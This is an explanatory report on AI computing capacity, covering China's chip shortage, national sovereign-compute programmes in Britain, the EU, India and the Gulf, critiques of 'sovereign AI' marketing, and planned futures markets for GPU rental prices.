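Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip embargo in 2024, and developers are still short of advanced chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle. Daily use of AI models in China rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

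Wu had an interest in telling shareholders that business was good, so companies' actions abroad are stronger evidence. Chinese money accounts for about a third of the $49 billion invested in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor, and ByteDance alone has put in more than $2.1 billion. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect China's largest cloud companies to double the capacity they lease overseas between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. The companies would have little reason to lease abroad if idle data centres in China could do the same work.

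China's main shortage is of chips, rather than buildings or power. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, about 22% of the world total in their figures, while China has only about 10% of the world's AI compute. Many older Chinese sites served small customers who rented a few racks each. Some racks may be empty because their owners can't get the chips to fill them.

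In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said "the real problem" was that China had a surplus and a shortage of computing power at the same time. Zheng blamed mismatches in the type of chip, the time of day and the location. Training needs large clusters, while inference can use small groups of chips. Capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others. Customers are in places that lack power, away from the places where it is cheap.

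The sites' small size is probably the worst mismatch for leading laboratories. A developer that needs 10,000 connected chips can't simply use ten sites with 1,000 each, even if all ten are empty. Local governments planned many of these sites in 2023 and 2024, when they expected companies to train their own models. Most companies instead wanted to adapt or run existing models, often close to their users, so the sites are also too remote for many other customers.

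Poor software compatibility is one reason weaker chips sit unused, according to *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026). Developers have spent years writing programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software tools. Moving those programs to a Chinese chip takes engineers' time, so a small company may find it cheaper to wait for an Nvidia chip than to use an idle Chinese one.

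### Domestic chips and Nvidia

Beijing also restricts what Chinese companies buy. According to CryptoRank, officials told technology companies in 2025 to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, and advised them not to use the H20 in projects involving government or public data. The case-by-case import licences for the H200 continue this policy.

The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. Planners want to give domestic chipmakers a reliable market and make developers write software for their chips. The policy leaves Chinese AI companies with less compute while domestic chips are scarce, but it may bring benefits later if better software makes those chips easier to use.

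Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). The claim is believable, but it rests on Huawei's own data, and the company admits that market shares are hard to measure. Two governments also restrict Nvidia's sales in China, so outselling it doesn't show that supply is adequate. Huawei conceded in September that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026)). It also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027, and Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

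Huxiu reports an estimate that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic ones exceeds 4.2 million. That would leave about 40% of demand unmet.

The estimate is very uncertain. Output depends on the proportion of chips that work, which SMIC doesn't publish, and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which American rules restrict. The count also depends on what is called a chip, because Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces of processor silicon in one package, and counting the pieces gives twice the number of finished products. Precautionary orders may also inflate the demand figure.

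If the estimate is roughly right, the 879,000 American chips that Washington had approved for China by May 2026 would fill about half the gap by number, and probably more by computing power. Chinese developers would benefit immediately, but Beijing would have to accept more dependence on American chips, which its chip policy is meant to end.

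## How do other countries try to secure compute of their own?

Most governments can buy compute, subsidise it or offer something in exchange for it. They can't withhold advanced chips from other countries, as the United States does, and they have little prospect of replacing those chips with their own, as China hopes to. The goal is usually called "sovereign compute", meaning capacity that a state regards as under its own control, though governments and companies disagree about what control requires.

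| | Budget | Target | Capacity so far | Who gets to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £250 million at first, then more than £1 billion | Twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030 | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel GPUs in the first two machines | Researchers and start-ups apply for free time |
| European Union | About €7 billion for 2021–27, plus €20 billion sought for "gigafactories" | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Shared supercomputers, the largest with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Researchers and companies apply for free time |
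| India | About 100 billion rupees ($1.14 billion) for its whole AI programme | At least 10,000 GPUs | 34,381 GPUs | Approved users rent at a discount |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No comparable public budget | 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, and a first order of 18,000 chips in Saudi Arabia | First 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi due in 2026 | Local companies and their American partners sell it |

Britain and the EU count machines that public bodies own. India counts GPUs that private companies own and the government has arranged for others to rent. The Gulf figures are mostly for planned capacity.

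### Britain's changing plans

In March 2023 the British government's Future of Compute Review reported that the country had about 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and none of the 25 fastest machines. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who also worked at Google, led the review. It recommended an exascale supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations per second) for general science and at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips for researchers. The Conservative government promised both and chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine.

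Labour won the election of July 2024 and cancelled the Edinburgh project a month later, saying the previous government had promised money it didn't have. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the cancelled £900 million project as an example of how political uncertainty disrupts long-term computing plans. The government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Builders had completed the building's frame by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), so the project has lost at least a year.

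The cancellation did not affect two smaller AI machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Together they formed the first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which cost £250 million. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn and 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI. Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an H100-generation GPU.

Researchers apply for time and pay nothing. The simplest route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. That is about five GPUs running continuously, enough to test a method but not to train a large model. Larger projects apply through other competitions.

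*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of the AIRR that the government commissioned from the consultants London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said their access had led to new innovations, products or services. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. But people who receive free computing time have an incentive to praise it, and a survey of them can't show what they would have achieved with money to rent GPUs instead.

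In June 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced an extra £1 billion to increase Britain's compute capacity twentyfold and turn the country from "an AI taker to an AI maker" (Computer Weekly's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with £1bn AI boost* (2025)). Twenty supercomputers the size of Isambard-AI would contain about 109,000 GPUs, or 0.6% of the world's current AI compute by Stanford HAI's count. The target requires capacity to grow only 1.8-fold a year for five years, while the world total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it nearly 400 times over the same period. At those rates, Britain could meet its target while its public share of the world's compute fell by about 95%. The effect is already visible in supercomputer rankings, where Isambard-AI fell from 11th in the world in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

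A twentyfold increase may still be useful, since research doesn't have to match OpenAI's spending. Demand is a better guide to how much Britain needs, but the figures for it are poor. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in start-ups and gives them time on the AIRR, received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours (Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). Isambard-AI would take 17 months to supply that much if it did nothing else. But the time is free, and some applicants would surely have asked for less if they had to pay for it, since the total would cost $168 million at $2.50 an hour.

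Another official estimate looks wrong by a wide margin. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis put current British demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the current figure would take about 4 million H100s running all year, nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of the demand, but that share would be at least a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The trend may be right, but the totals seem too unreliable for planning power supply.

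### The sovereign compute strategy

By June 2026 the UK government's interest had moved from scientists' access to computers towards the companies that design chips. Starmer announced "a new strategy to develop sovereign compute capability", which includes buying about £400 million of specialist AI chips (Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*). The purchases are part of a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan that also funds British chip firms, according to Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026).

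The plan's largest item is £750 million for another AI supercomputer, due in 2030. This machine is separate from Edinburgh's, which has the same funding, and DSIT was still looking for a site when it published *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. It will combine established processors with newer designs, and ministers want British-designed chips to form "a crucial part of the system" (UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*). The £400 million comes out of the £750 million. It is split between new inference chips (£150 million) and more specialised ones (£250 million), according to Capacity's *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026).

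A chip start-up finds it hard to win its first big customer, because few companies will build a data centre around an untested product. A government can solve that problem by promising to buy the chips. But it may get less computing for its money, and researchers will have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, as Chinese developers are doing now. A purchase that helps British chip designers may therefore not be the best one for British scientists.

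Starmer has since left office, so another government will have to carry out the plan. In ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), academics at Cambridge had already called Britain's approach fragmented and asked for a single strategy covering research, industry and procurement. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to write an AI sovereignty plan, warning that Britain could otherwise become "a high-value AI customer" (Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

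A guest article on a University of Bristol website, *UK Sovereign AI*, describes an event in 2026 in which British firms had begun building products on a leading AI model and lost access to it overnight because of a decision in another country. The article concludes that for anyone who rents AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". A national supercomputer alone wouldn't have restored the firms' access to the model. They would also have needed a model they were free to run themselves, either a British one or one whose developer had published its parameters.

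### European factories and gigafactories

The EU shares the cost of supercomputers among its members through a body called EuroHPC. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its budget at about €7 billion for 2021–27. Researchers anywhere in the EU can apply for free computing time, and so can companies if they agree to publish their results. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. The EU paid half of JUPITER's €500 million cost, and German governments paid the rest.

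In late 2024 the EU began setting up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and other companies. It planned to have 15 by 2026, along with nine new or upgraded supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites. The EU's AI factories are public services, unlike the profit-making data centres that Huang calls by the same name.

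In 2025 the European Commission announced a more ambitious plan to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It expected private investors to provide most of the money. At 2 kilowatts per chip, five sites would draw about a gigawatt. OpenAI has committed roughly twice the Commission's budget for each gigawatt it plans. Europe may be able to build more cheaply, but the budget leaves little margin for unexpected costs.

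Private investors will also want paying customers. A company that trains large models needs a whole cluster for months, while a supercomputing centre usually divides its time among hundreds of projects. Europe has few companies that train large models, so a gigafactory might rent capacity to American ones, which could be profitable but isn't what most supporters intend.

Nagar and Eaves doubt that even these programmes are large enough to close Europe's gap with the United States. They also ask whether public compute should go only to people who produce knowledge for everyone or to domestic companies too. The EU has so far chosen to supply both groups.

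### India's discount on private chips

Cloud companies, not the government, own most of the GPUs in India's programme. The government invites these companies to bid, agrees an hourly price with them and lists their GPUs on a public portal. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply there, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the listed companies' total at 34,381 GPUs, more than three times the original target of 10,000.

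The compute scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for models, data sets and training. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the mission's total budget at about 100 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion. Users have typically paid around 65 rupees (74 US cents) for a GPU-hour. If that is 60% of the full price, the government pays the remaining 43 rupees or so. Keeping every listed GPU busy for a year would then cost the government 13 billion rupees, or about $150 million.

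That is a cheap way to give people access to six times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has, though some are less powerful. The government also avoids owning machines that will soon be out of date, but it has to keep paying as long as users need the discount. The number of listed GPUs doesn't show how many are in use or how many the companies would have bought anyway. Chinese cities' computing vouchers have the same weakness.

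The subsidy makes compute more affordable without making it much more independent, because the companies still buy their chips from abroad. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture but were writing in a personal capacity, defend this kind of compromise. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it among data, compute, models and norms, meaning local languages, values and rules. A government chooses how much to spend on each and how open to be to foreign technology. In their model it tries to maximise

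*W* = *α S* + (1 − *α*) *G*(*O*) − *λ P*(*O*)

*S* is a weighted average of the country's control over the four areas. *O* is openness, on a scale from 0 (no foreign participation) to 1. *G* is the benefit of openness, *P* is the exposure to foreign pressure that openness brings, *α* is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, and *λ* is its dislike of risk.

Spending has diminishing returns in each area. If the first billion dollars gave a country half of all possible control over compute, the second would raise it to 75% and the third to 87.5%. Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to data control multiplied by compute control, so a country with plenty of chips but no data of its own gets no bonus. The best plan divides the money so that an extra dollar would do equal good in every area, and increases openness until the next step would add as much risk as benefit.

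The model is useful because it treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. It can't be used to calculate how much India should spend, since nobody has measured the parameters. A balanced plan also comes out best largely because the model assumes diminishing returns. Training a leading AI model may instead have increasing returns, because a cluster half the necessary size can be nearly useless.

### Energy and capital for chips

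The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, while American AI companies are short of power and need a lot of capital. The US government controls access to the chips. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the local company G42. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate one gigawatt of it, called Stargate UAE. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years.

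Syed and colleagues report plans for 2.5 million Nvidia chips on the Abu Dhabi campus. If they were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 5.7 million H100s, a third of the world's current AI compute. In November 2025 the American government gave its first approvals, allowing G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance was 1.4% of the number planned for the campus.

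Saudi Arabia's first order was for 18,000 chips, which Syed and colleagues describe as committed in one passage and procured in another. This ambiguity is common with Gulf projects, because their announcements rarely make clear whether chips have been promised, bought or put into operation.

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so the Gulf's main attraction is probably that the state can quickly provide a site, a power station and financing.

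Water is a more serious limit. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the UAE with evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year. At that rate, 2.5 million chips would need about 84 billion litres a year, in a country that gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination. The campus is unlikely to rely on evaporative cooling. Immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid that carries heat away, would cut water use by 98%.

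The same researchers estimate that their 1,024-GPU cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid and 412 tonnes in Sweden. Bangladesh's AI policy calls for central purchasing of GPUs but doesn't discuss where to put them, though more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year. A poorer country in that position may do better to rent compute from abroad than to insist on local machines, unless its data can't legally or safely leave.

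### Sovereignty as a product

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country controls, and Nvidia has done more than any other company to spread the phrase. Nvidia defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks". The definition doesn't mention the nation's own chips. In early 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments meeting in Dubai that every country needed sovereign AI because it "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

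A country that accepts this argument needs its own data centre even if a neighbouring country has spare capacity. This benefits Nvidia, which gains customers that are less likely than cloud companies to design their own chips.

Nvidia has brought the phrase "sovereign AI" into British politics. In 2025 it titled a blog post after a government slogan, NVIDIA's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’*, and described the slogan as Starmer's ambition. On the same day it convened a UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, whose founding members included BAE Systems, Barclays and BT. A year later, in NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, the company wrote that Huang and Starmer had made the "AI maker" declaration together.

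*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have turned sovereignty, a disputed political value, into something they can sell. The researchers read Nvidia's blog posts about sovereignty from 2019 to 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. They compared these with how American and British oil companies presented themselves in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry.

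In political science, sovereignty can mean that a state controls what crosses its borders, exercises effective authority at home, keeps outsiders from deciding its affairs, or is recognized by other states. A seller can offer one of these and still call its product sovereign. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer European customers "sovereign" cloud services that keep data inside the EU, which helps control what crosses its borders. But American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, so the services do much less to prevent outside interference. France's digital minister has called such offers "sovereignty-washing".

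The comparison with oil is mainly about which skills local workers learned. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to build the nation. Oil companies across the region trained local workers, but mostly to operate equipment, and research and engineering stayed abroad. When governments later took ownership of their oil, they still needed foreign experts. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company also used complicated royalty formulas, which turned arguments about who should control the oil into arguments about how to calculate Iran's share.

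Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's training programmes, which have reached more than 100,000 developers in India. Nvidia's tools for building models are open source, but businesses that use them in finished products need a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that list price, licensing a cluster the size of Isambard-AI would cost about $25 million a year. Developers who know only these tools will also find it harder to switch to another company's chips.

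One proposal is to measure what a country learns from its contracts with AI companies. After nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on how much they spent on local wages, training and research. A government could score AI companies in a similar way, counting general engineering skills separately from skills tied to one company's products. The score would be easy to write into a contract and would give officials a better basis for judging bids than the label "sovereign".

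The researchers admit that their analogy is limited, because oil companies came for a resource the host country owned, while Nvidia brings the valuable resource with it. But they argue that AI companies can also take things away, such as data, energy and the work of poorly paid people who label text in local languages. Their evidence on this is weaker, since marketing material shows how companies sell sovereignty but not what the contracts require or whether any government has lost control as a result.

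### Territory, provider and chip

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, offers a clearer way to judge such claims by separating the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that runs it and the nationality of the company that designed its chips. Each gives a different government some control. The host country can apply its laws, inspect the building or cut off the power. The provider's home country can give the company orders. The provider can also act on its own, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud services. The chip designer's home country can block future shipments.

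Isambard-AI does well on two of these tests. It is in Bristol, and the University of Bristol runs it with public money, so British officials decide who uses it and no foreign company can close a customer's account. It fails the test on chips, which Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company like Nvidia, built the machine.

The risk from Britain's dependence on American chips is fairly slow to take effect. The United States can't easily stop Isambard-AI, which is already running in Bristol, but it could withhold spare parts, software support or a replacement. Isambard-AI is slipping down the rankings so quickly that a refusal would matter within a few years. Using British-designed chips in the 2030 supercomputer would reduce the dependence on Nvidia, though a factory in another country would probably have to make them.

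Stargate UAE gives the country less independence than the project's size suggests. It is on UAE territory, but American companies will operate it with American chips. The UAE may reasonably think that hosting OpenAI and Oracle makes Washington less likely to cut it off. That protection comes from shared interests and depends on relations with Washington staying good.

### What governments name and omit

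A country needs much more than chips, providers and buildings. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) uses a list of 137 supply chain elements, from helium and chip design to data centre capacity. Their team at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy checked which elements appeared in each of 117 policy and regulatory documents. The documents came from the EU, the OECD and most of a group of 47 countries and territories.

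About a third of all references were to four elements: public subsidies and investment, bodies that set standards, rules about where data is held, and national or specialised data sets. About 45 elements, a third of the list, didn't appear in any document. Liu and Turobov conclude that governments notice finished products such as language models but tend to miss materials, chip design, packaging and networking hardware.

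A count of mentions is a rough measure, because a government may cover materials in a mining law or semiconductor strategy outside the 117 documents, and most countries have no reason to plan for every part of the chain. Still, while packaging needs a factory, the four most frequently mentioned items are all ones a ministry can address without industrial capacity, by announcing a subsidy, a standard or a data rule.

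Governments also overlook strengths they already have. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, only one of them from Swiss territory, so Swiss officials can regulate companies whose factories are abroad. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are supplied from Vietnam's territory, including chip assembly and testing, so Vietnamese officials can regulate foreign-owned factories. Qatar's policies focus on data, although the country is one of the world's largest producers of helium, which chip factories need.

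A small country may gain more security from supplying something others can't easily replace than from having a national supercomputer. The Netherlands has less than 1% of the world's people and little AI compute, but nobody can make leading chips without ASML's machines. Few countries have a company like ASML, and the Netherlands has still faced American pressure over its exports, so having one doesn't guarantee independence.

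### Who benefits from public compute?

Public money for compute often goes to the companies whose dominance prompted the spending. The AI Now Institute objected in 2021 that public money for an American research cloud would go to the large technology companies supplying it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, reached a similar conclusion after examining schemes in several countries. Its report, *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts.

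Davies and Vipra divide public compute into general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller centres, and subsidies for customers of commercial clouds. Subsidies like India's carry the most direct risk of paying the existing companies, and Davies and Vipra judge that subsidies alone can't contribute to sovereignty. Public machines keep more control in public hands but can still strengthen Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker. At the H100's release price, the GPUs in the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer would have cost about $185 million, more than half of the £250 million first stage of the country's AI Research Resource (AIRR).

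The objection is stronger for cloud companies than for Nvidia. A researcher who builds a project on a company's cloud may become a paying customer when the free credits run out. Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it gets, so a British order barely affects its income. It benefits more from another generation of scientists learning its software.

The case for public provision of compute starts from the market's failure to pay enough for some kinds of knowledge. Nagar and Eaves point out that anyone can use a scientific discovery and one person's use leaves no less for others, so its discoverer can rarely charge what it is worth. Universities produce such public goods and increasingly need AI chips to do it, but they can't outbid companies that sell what they make. Compute isn't a public good, because two projects can't use the same GPU-hour. The argument therefore justifies free compute for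 researchers who will publish their results, but it is much weaker for a start-up that plans to sell its model.

It also suggests that existing schemes are small. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource provides computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. Isambard-AI alone has slightly more GPUs than that, for a much smaller research community.

Davies and Vipra want governments to keep industry lobbyists away from compute strategies, use purchasing to encourage new suppliers, and attach conditions to free access. Some programmes already do part of this. EuroHPC makes companies publish their results, and Britain has set aside £400 million for newer kinds of chips. The Sovereign AI Fund takes stakes in start-ups as well as giving them compute, so taxpayers may get something back if one succeeds, though a foreign company could still buy it. The fund's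 applicants are already asking for more GPU-hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

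## Can compute be traded like oil or grain?

Companies and governments mostly get compute through private contracts, grants or their own machines, so it has no widely accepted public price, as oil and wheat do. In 2026 several exchanges planned futures contracts on the cost of renting Nvidia chips to try to create one. If their plans work, compute will become a commodity in the strict sense, with units that traders treat as interchangeable.

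A futures contract fixes a price now for something due later. When the Iran war drove up the price of jet fuel, Lufthansa had already used hedging contracts to lock in pre-war prices for more than 80% of its upcoming purchases (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*).

Exchanges can offer such contracts only when traders agree on what they are trading. In the nineteenth century, American exchanges standardized the quantity, quality, delivery place and delivery date of grain contracts, which left only the price open. Oil took longer because crude differs from field to field. Airlines and hauliers wanted protection after the price shocks of the 1970s, but grades such as Brent took years to become accepted standards.

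### The planned contracts

CME Group, a large American exchange operator, announced in May 2026 that it would list compute futures with Silicon Data, a New York company that tracks GPU rental prices. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century" in the announcement, which FX News Group reprinted as *CME Group, Silicon Data collaborate to launch compute futures*.

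In August, CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out the terms for two contracts, one based on the rental price of the H100 and the other on that of the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months. The contracts settle in cash rather than by delivery of GPUs. When a contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index.

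Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced a similar plan a few days after CME. Its partner is Ornn, a start-up with its own index. Architect, a smaller trading company, has also planned compute futures. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on how to meter compute, describes another plan, which Nodal Exchange announced in September.

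| Exchange | Source of the price | Chips | Type of contract | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100, B200 | Monthly futures | Waiting for approval |
| ICE | Ornn | H100, H200, B200 and others possible | Futures | Announced |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | H100 and B200 generations | Futures | Announced |
| Kalshi | Ornn | Five types | Yes-or-no bets | Trading |

In August 2026, users of Kalshi, a prediction market, could bet on whether the H200's average rent that month would be above $5 an hour. A "yes" bet cost 30 cents on 6 August and would pay $1 if correct and nothing otherwise. Similar bets on the H100 were already available in April, as Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026* shows.

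### How a rental price index works

To build an index, a data company collects rents for one type of chip, removes or adjusts those with unusual terms, and averages what remains. The result depends heavily on which rents the company collects and how much weight it gives each one.

Suppose three companies rent out H100s on the same day. The first rents out 500 GPU-hours at $2.20 each, the second 300 at $2.60 and the third 200 at $3.00. A simple average of the three prices is $2.60, but an average weighted by hours is $2.48. For someone with futures on 730,000 GPU-hours, that 12-cent difference is worth $87,600.

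Compute price indices differ in what they measure. Silicon Data's track on-demand rents, which customers pay when they make no long commitment. ICE says Ornn's index will use only completed transactions, according to FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced an index of one-year H100 contracts and reported a 40% rise in rents. A developer with a one-year lease would learn more from that index than from one based on hourly rentals.

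The prices of leases of different lengths also imply a forecast of future prices. If a one-year lease costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year lease costs $2.20, the implied price for the second year is $2.00, because the average of $2.40 and $2.00 is $2.20. Silicon Data publishes these "implied forward rates", which SiliconANGLE (2026) says could help companies plan multiyear projects.

### A hedge, and what it misses

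A developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month, or 730,000 GPU-hours. At the current rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, the spot price used in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), this would cost $1.752 million. The developer buys 1,000 futures contracts at $2.40 in case the rent rises.

| | Index and rent fall to $1.80 | Index and rent rise to $3.00 | Index rises to $3.00, rent to $3.30 |
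|---|---|---|---|
| Rent paid | $1,314,000 | $2,190,000 | $2,409,000 |
| Gain or loss on futures | −$438,000 | +$438,000 | +$438,000 |
| Total cost | $1,752,000 | $1,752,000 | $1,971,000 |
| Cost above plan | $0 | $0 | $219,000 |

The hedge works fully as long as the developer's rent moves with the index. In the last column, its rent rises by 90 cents while the index rises by 60, so the futures cover only two-thirds of the increase. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that capacity varies by chip, location and contract terms, any of which could cause a mismatch.

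If the developer knew its rent always moved one and a half times as much as the index, it could buy 1,500 contracts instead of 1,000, and the gain would cover the whole rent increase. But nobody has enough price history to rely on such a ratio, because the chips, the customers and the indices are all fairly new.

At CME's planned rates for non-members, trading 1,000 contracts would cost $6,850 in fees, less than 0.4% of the rent. Having enough cash could be a bigger problem, because futures exchanges collect losses daily. If the index fell to $1.80, the developer might have to pay $438,000 before it had saved anything on rent.

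The same hedge would be awkward on Kalshi because a yes-or-no bet pays the same whether the rent is a cent or a dollar above the threshold. The developer could combine bets at ten-cent intervals, buying 73,000 at each of six levels from $2.40 to $2.90. Those 438,000 bets would pay $438,000 if the index reached $3.00, but the developer would have to pay for them all upfront. In July 2026 traders held only about 517,000 open contracts across all of Kalshi's GPU markets, so hedging 1,000 chips for one month would have nearly doubled the total.

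### The regulator's questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* on 19 August 2026. In it, the agency calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity" but doubts that it has the fungibility, standardisation and liquidity that a futures market normally needs.

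American law treats almost anything with a futures contract as a commodity, including interest rates but excluding onions. Compute can therefore count as a commodity for the CFTC before traders treat it as one, so the document isn't really contradicting itself.

A good is fungible if a buyer doesn't care which unit arrives. Two H100s are nearly identical, but one may have a fast connection to thousands of others while the other has none. Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* argues that users want services, such as a training run or inference capacity, rather than hardware.

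Oil also varies, and traders price many types of crude at a premium or discount to Brent. Developers could likewise sign leases at "the index plus 30 cents". This works if the gap stays fairly steady. In a shortage, rents for large connected clusters may well rise faster than rents for single chips, so the developers with the most at stake would lose protection when they needed it.

An earlier attempt to trade computing power failed over standardisation. In 2014 the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse launched a marketplace for spare cloud capacity. Its chief executive later said that general-purpose processors had been too difficult to standardise and different clouds too expensive to connect, according to an Economist article reposted in Climateer Invest's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026).

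Nvidia's dominance makes a standard contract easier to define for now, since an exchange can name a popular chip. But *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the gap between chip generations at 18 to 24 months and warns that the chip behind a 12-month contract might be obsolete by delivery. CME plans to list contracts three years ahead, when the H100 will be seven years old. It can add contracts for newer chips, but each one divides traders among more markets.

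One alternative is a unit that covers every chip. Silicon Data's "standardized compute unit" equals one H100 working in 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in "degrees" of compute, using the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. An H100 running at its top 16-bit speed provides about 3.2 degrees in an hour. Like FLOP, such units leave out memory and connections between chips, so they may count hours as equal even when customers value them quite differently.

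A liquid market has enough buyers and sellers for anyone to trade quickly without moving the price much. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* describes the H100 rental market as liquid. The CFTC is less sure because most of the money is in private contracts with unpublished prices.

Trading in Kalshi's GPU markets totalled $4.4 million through 27 July 2026, while more than $70 billion of oil futures are traded every day. The research firm Allium found that two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final result. In the hedge above, a 10% error would be $175,000.

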